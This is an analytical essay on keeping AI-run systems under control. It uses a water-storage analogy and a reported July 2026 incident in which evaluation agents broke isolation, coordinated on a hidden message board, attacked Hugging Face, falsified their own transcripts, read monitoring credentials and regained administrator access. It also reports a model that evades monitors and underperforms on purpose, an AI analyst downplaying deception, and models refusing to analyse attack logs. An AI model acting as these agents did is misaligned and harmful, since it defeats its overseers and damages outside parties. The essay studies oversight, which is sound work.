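Bounded authority limits how fast an error can do harm, whatever its cause. If the pump controllers reject any command more than 2 percent from the day's schedule, the agents can lower storage by at most 2 ML a day. The operators then have at least three days to notice, decide and act before storage reaches the 4 ML reserve. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* calls part of this response time *control lag*, the number of steps between detecting an anomaly and getting a corrective signal to the model. The limit on commands must be tight enough to leave time for the whole response.

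The limit must be in the equipment or the software around the model. Similarly, Telukunta and colleagues would enforce ceilings on cost and running time at the gateway to outside resources, not in the model's instructions. The limit must also cover everything the agents can set. Eslami and Yu rank AI controllers in five levels of authority, from carrying out a fixed rule to rewriting their own goals while they run. An agent at the highest level could lower the storage target from 10 ML to 3 ML and then keep storage exactly at the new target.

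The rate limit works only together with the gauge, since storage adds up even small errors.

Telukunta and colleagues would also adjust the agents' authority to their performance. With a target of 99.9 percent correct decisions and 10,000 decisions a month, the agents have an error budget of ten a month. As they use it up, more of their decisions go to people for review. The scheme counts only the errors that someone finds, so it depends on independent sensors too.

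The last choice is a simple fallback controller, such as a switch that runs the pumps at full rate when storage is below 9 ML and stops them above 11 ML. Its complete model fits in one sentence, its only memory is whether the pumps are on, and an engineer can check it by hand. Because the fallback takes the AI out of the control loop, nobody has to understand or change the AI's trained dispositions in an emergency.

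The fallback has to take over early enough to protect the 4 ML reserve. If switching takes a day and the agents can drain 2 ML in that time, the operators must start the switch at 6 ML or above. The pumps at full rate must also deliver more than the network uses, or storage will keep falling after the switch. Operators can confirm both conditions in a drill with the agents disconnected, and they need to repeat it when demand grows or the pumps age.

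## Judging whether present AI systems meet the condition

The four requirements for AI-run infrastructure assume that overseers have a model of the AI system good enough to interpret its readings. Including that assumption, there are five things to check. Most of the evidence comes from observations by developers and outside investigators. The best-documented case is from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

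### Who saw what in July 2026

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran the agents in an isolated environment and switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. Some agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, but most of the activity came from an internal research model that it never meant to release.

OpenAI had also meant to isolate the agents from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them shared an unsanctioned message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had two of its staff and a Redwood Research employee at OpenAI's offices for six days in total.

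The board was text on a service that OpenAI ran, so OpenAI had physical access to all of it. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date | What showed | Who saw it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | An internal team | Agents were still using a board in late June |
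| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which staff traced to the cyber evaluation and its message board | On-call staff, after an alert | They advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | A failed service, and signs that agents had administrator rights over it | Incident responders, after an alert | They took the service offline that day. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | A new message board, then the attack | Nobody at OpenAI recognized it | About 700 agents took part |
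| 16 July | An intrusion into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | It disclosed the attack publicly |
| 19–20 July | Unusual account activity in OpenAI's research systems | Responders, after an alert | They stopped the evaluation and linked it to Hugging Face |

The dangerous behaviour was therefore visible more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. The on-call staff knew about the message board on 27 June, but according to OpenAI, neither its existence nor its significance was apparent in early July to the leaders responsible for incident response. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

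METR's account covers only part of the incident. OpenAI set the period and the seven questions, could redact non-public information, and did not let METR query the research model. Commenters on a forum copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, argued that an investigation on such terms isn't independent. METR writes that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some judgement calls in the drafting. This matters more for its interpretation of motives than for its counts, since METR had a copy of the board's messages.

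### A usable model

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight, which laws and standards often treat as one. *Control* means technical and operational measures, such as a speed limiter, taken before or while a system runs to prevent failures. *Oversight* means reviewing what a system has done, for example by auditing last month's log, or setting policy for it, in order to detect failures, repair them and discourage new ones.

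Manheim and Homewood, citing Kalman, write that control depends on a known system and sufficient feedback. If nobody monitors the system, someone must have worked out in advance every relevant scenario in which a limit has to apply. Engineers do this routinely for fuel injector pumps, but Manheim and Homewood conclude that it becomes impossible if the context changes or the system's scope of action is unconstrained. Even under the weaker condition, someone needs grounds for believing that whatever the model omits is harmless.

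OpenAI lacked those grounds. It thought one shared service in the test environment was there for agents to install software. The agents also used it to write to each other, so any model that treated them as separate systems was wrong. After OpenAI blocked the route they used in June, the agents found another within days.

Overseers could build on some regularities. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from the hardest 22 percent. METR found that the agents who first looked for ways to cheat had usually received a task that was accidentally impossible. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during such an evaluation. This tendency could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding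 software of the public ChatGPT product.

That last result is encouraging, but it also shows how little a finding about a model carries over from one setup to another. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) therefore treats the model, its harness, its environment and whoever delegates the work as one configured system.

Test data may also be misleading, because frontier models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and change their behaviour. An overseer who fits a model of the system to this data learns how it behaves under test, which may differ from how it behaves in use.

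### Dangerous tendencies that show

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that this text is useful to monitor because developers reward the final answer during the main training phase and don't directly supervise the steps. The steps may therefore contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave. From about 1,300 transcripts that included this text, METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers. METR probably could not have determined this from a record of their actions alone.

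In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a study of how long such readings will last. The researchers reviewed the literature and interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-governmental organizations and universities. They identify more than twenty distinct ways oversight could degrade. They conclude that its present foundations are likely to erode unless someone intervenes, and that newer methods are not mature enough to replace them. These conclusions are judgements rather than measurements, and they cover only the period before AI fully automates AI research.

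They rank the chain of thought as the most informative signal at present. Watching only a system's actions gives minimum oversight, which is adequate when a harmful action is obviously incriminating. Methods that examine a model's internal calculations are a possible backstop. The simplest of these, small detectors trained on the model's internal activity, are just coming into use. *Rogue AI agents* describes detectors that pick up signs of risk before an agent acts. It cautions that they may partly be responding to evidence already in the text, and that models could learn to game a detector that determines whether they may act.

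UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the study, states that existing techniques "largely work well" for today's systems but that reasoning in hidden internal states would severely weaken monitoring. The experts disagreed about whether models that reason this way will replace those that reason in text.

OpenAI has since adopted part of that approach in GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) describes the technique, called *recurrent depth*. In an ordinary language model, each piece of text passes through the layers of the network once, and the model then writes out a result that people can read. With recurrent depth, a block of layers feeds its output back into itself several times before the model writes anything. The intermediate results are lists of numbers, and Liu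 and colleagues proved that in this case a reader of the output can fail to recover the state.

Kahn reports that studies found savings of 50 to 90 percent in computing power, so other developers have a reason to copy the design. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several of his colleagues replied that OpenAI had limited its use of the design to keep the reasoning readable. Several critics accepted that Astra itself might remain readable but worried about the precedent. In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to prefer designs that have to reason in text, other things being equal, until other methods give similar insight.

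OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its own chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text.

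OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitors, which limits what they show about everyday use. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the model's system card, OpenAI's detailed safety document, as reporting that monitorability fell in its standard evaluations, which include conditions without that instruction. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* says the card calls the decrease "substantial".

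The change was also fast. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that 13 reasoning models could not reliably follow simple instructions about their own reasoning, such as avoiding certain words (summarized in Bishop (2026), *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking*). By September, Forkast reported scores for this ability of 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9 percent for Astra. A monitoring plan that relied on the March result would have been out of date within six months.

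### A hidden remainder that settles by itself

Some of the July agents' state did disappear, because each run's context window was lost when the run ended. METR found that activity on the board fell sharply after many runs stopped early on 12 July, although it could not find out why so many stopped at once.

Like the stored note in the water network, the material and accounts that agents left outside their context windows last until someone deletes them. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access. The next day, responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

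Training may have preserved the behaviour too. OpenAI says the research agents that set up the July board came from a model that was in training while agents had the earlier board and unintended internet access. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. Nobody has published a comparison with a model trained without that opportunity, so the link is plausible but unproven. If it holds, the model's disposition remained after the old board was taken offline.

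The board also grew early on instead of decaying. Within a few hours of its first message, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. The later rise to 1,200 agents is harder to interpret, because OpenAI launched more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July.

However, most of this remainder is still text. Taylor and colleagues point out that current systems store memories and communicate in text, which people can read and delete. They expect this to become less certain, because future systems might store memories as lists of numbers or keep changing their weights between sessions. According to AISI's summary, developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on, so some of the loss could go unnoticed.

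### Inputs that conceal

Strong detectability matters when something inside the system reacts to what the overseers measure. The agents reacted this way in July. Their written reasoning shows they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify answers obtained in the wrong way. According to METR, OpenAI had not implemented such a check, but the agents still researched ways to falsify or delete their records. About 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small.

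METR also found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to evade detection by people, which is evidence against a general plan to deceive the overseers. The finding is less reassuring about the readings, because a falsified transcript misleads a human reader as much as it misleads a scorer.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including sensor credentials for its cybersecurity monitoring tool. Reading a credential does not alter a sensor, and the tool did raise the alert that ended the evaluation. But OpenAI could no longer assume that its sensors were independent of the agents.

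Concealment doesn't require any agent to falsify anything. One commenter on METR's report worried that misaligned coordination may not be obvious from any individual transcript. Overseers who check agents one at a time would then be like operators who know only the total level of two reservoirs.

OpenAI's case for Astra rests partly on better behaviour. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. On its own, this result could reflect either less misbehaviour or less detection, because Astra's reasoning is also harder to monitor. Suppose Sol misbehaves 100 times and the monitor flags 80 cases. If Astra gets 40 flags, it may have misbehaved 50 times with the monitor still catching 80 percent, or 100 times with the monitor catching only 40 percent.

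Astra also did better in tests of whether it respects security boundaries and stays within its authorized scope. These results support OpenAI's reading to the extent that the tests score actions and Astra doesn't recognize them as tests.

The remaining safeguard is a limit on what agents can do. OpenAI had limits in July, and the agents got past them. It has since tightened the isolation of its research systems, but it still has to show that the new limits hold against models more capable than those that got past the old ones.

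### Levers that work in time

An alert leads to a correction only if it comes before the harm is irreversible and reaches someone who can stop the system and decides to do so. On 27 June the alert came two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and staff could have stopped the run but decided not to. On 5 July responders acted the same day, and OpenAI resumed the evaluations two days later. On 20 July they again acted quickly, but the attack had begun nine days earlier.

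In Manheim and Homewood's terms, that last stop was oversight of the attack and control of whatever the agents would have done next. They class anomaly detection as preventive oversight but stress that it prevents nothing unless a control follows. Human approval can also be a formality, for example when a person's job is to confirm a decision the system has in effect already made. Zhu and Cai warn that having a takeover button available does not prove effective control.

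The July record still contains good evidence that people can act on outward signs alone. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all concerned activity on OpenAI's systems, not the agents' reasoning, and the last two led to effective action against the agents within about a day. Hugging Face had no access to the agents' text, but it found the intrusion and withdrew two stolen credentials before it knew who was responsible.

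Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* reports that two of Anthropic's models refused to analyse the attack logs for Hugging Face because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2 instead, a Chinese model whose weights are public. METR also had to delegate much of its reading to AI, mostly to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident. One AI analyst played down a deceptive act so much that METR called its account "substantially misleading". People need to be able to correct a system without relying on it, and this gets harder as the records grow too long for them to read.

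Developers' routine monitoring is more extensive than the incident might suggest. According to miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, OpenAI reported in March 2026 that less than 0.1 percent of its internal coding traffic went unmonitored. An AI monitor read the whole record of each session, including the chain of thought, within 30 minutes of the session's end and passed only problematic cases to people.

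OpenAI did not apply its automatic review system to the July evaluation. When it later ran the system on some of the July transcripts, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. This suggests the problem was more a lack of monitoring than a lack of detectable signs. OpenAI now monitors all tool use in Astra's external deployment and requires an alignment evaluation before internal use.

A response thirty minutes after a session ends would be soon enough for the water network, where operators have three days, but too late for an agent that can do irreversible damage within the session. In July, hundreds of agents were using one agent's discovery against Hugging Face within hours. The experts in AISI's study disagreed about whether safeguards that block or undo suspicious actions will be enough, or developers will also need stronger evidence beforehand that the model itself is safe.

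Stopping a model completely also takes time. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July. On 29 July it shut down one more version, which it had identified only after the first shutdown.

Outsiders often can't tell who has the power to stop a model. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* reports that the public record names a role that can approve temporary use of a model before an audit is finished, but not the role that could withdraw it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that intermittent oversight under the EU's AI Act does not give regulators the tools to intervene in what agents do. The Next Web says European reporting rules may not cover the internal model responsible for most of the July activity.

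### Verdicts

In the table, "inference" marks a verdict that follows from the evidence but that none of the sources states in this form.

| Requirement | Main evidence | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A usable model | Limits work for narrow, well-understood systems. The July agents used a channel that OpenAI had not foreseen, and behaviour changed greatly with the setup | Met for narrow systems with enforced limits, not for general agents | Manheim and Homewood for the principle; inference for today's agents |
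| Dangerous tendencies show | Signs appeared weeks before the July attack, and the chain of thought revealed motives. Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's | Partly met, and weakening | Stated by AISI for oversight in general and by OpenAI for Astra |
| The hidden remainder settles | Runs end and windows empty. Files, accounts and probably trained habits persisted | Not met without deliberate clean-up | Inference |
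| No concealing inputs | Agents falsified some of their own records, though rarely to evade people. Astra can evade monitors when instructed to | Not met for capable agents with wide access | Inference |
| Levers work in time | Staff stopped the agents on outward signs alone, but too late for Hugging Face. Monitoring has since widened | Levers exist, but not reliably in time | Inference; OpenAI concedes that it could have responded earlier |
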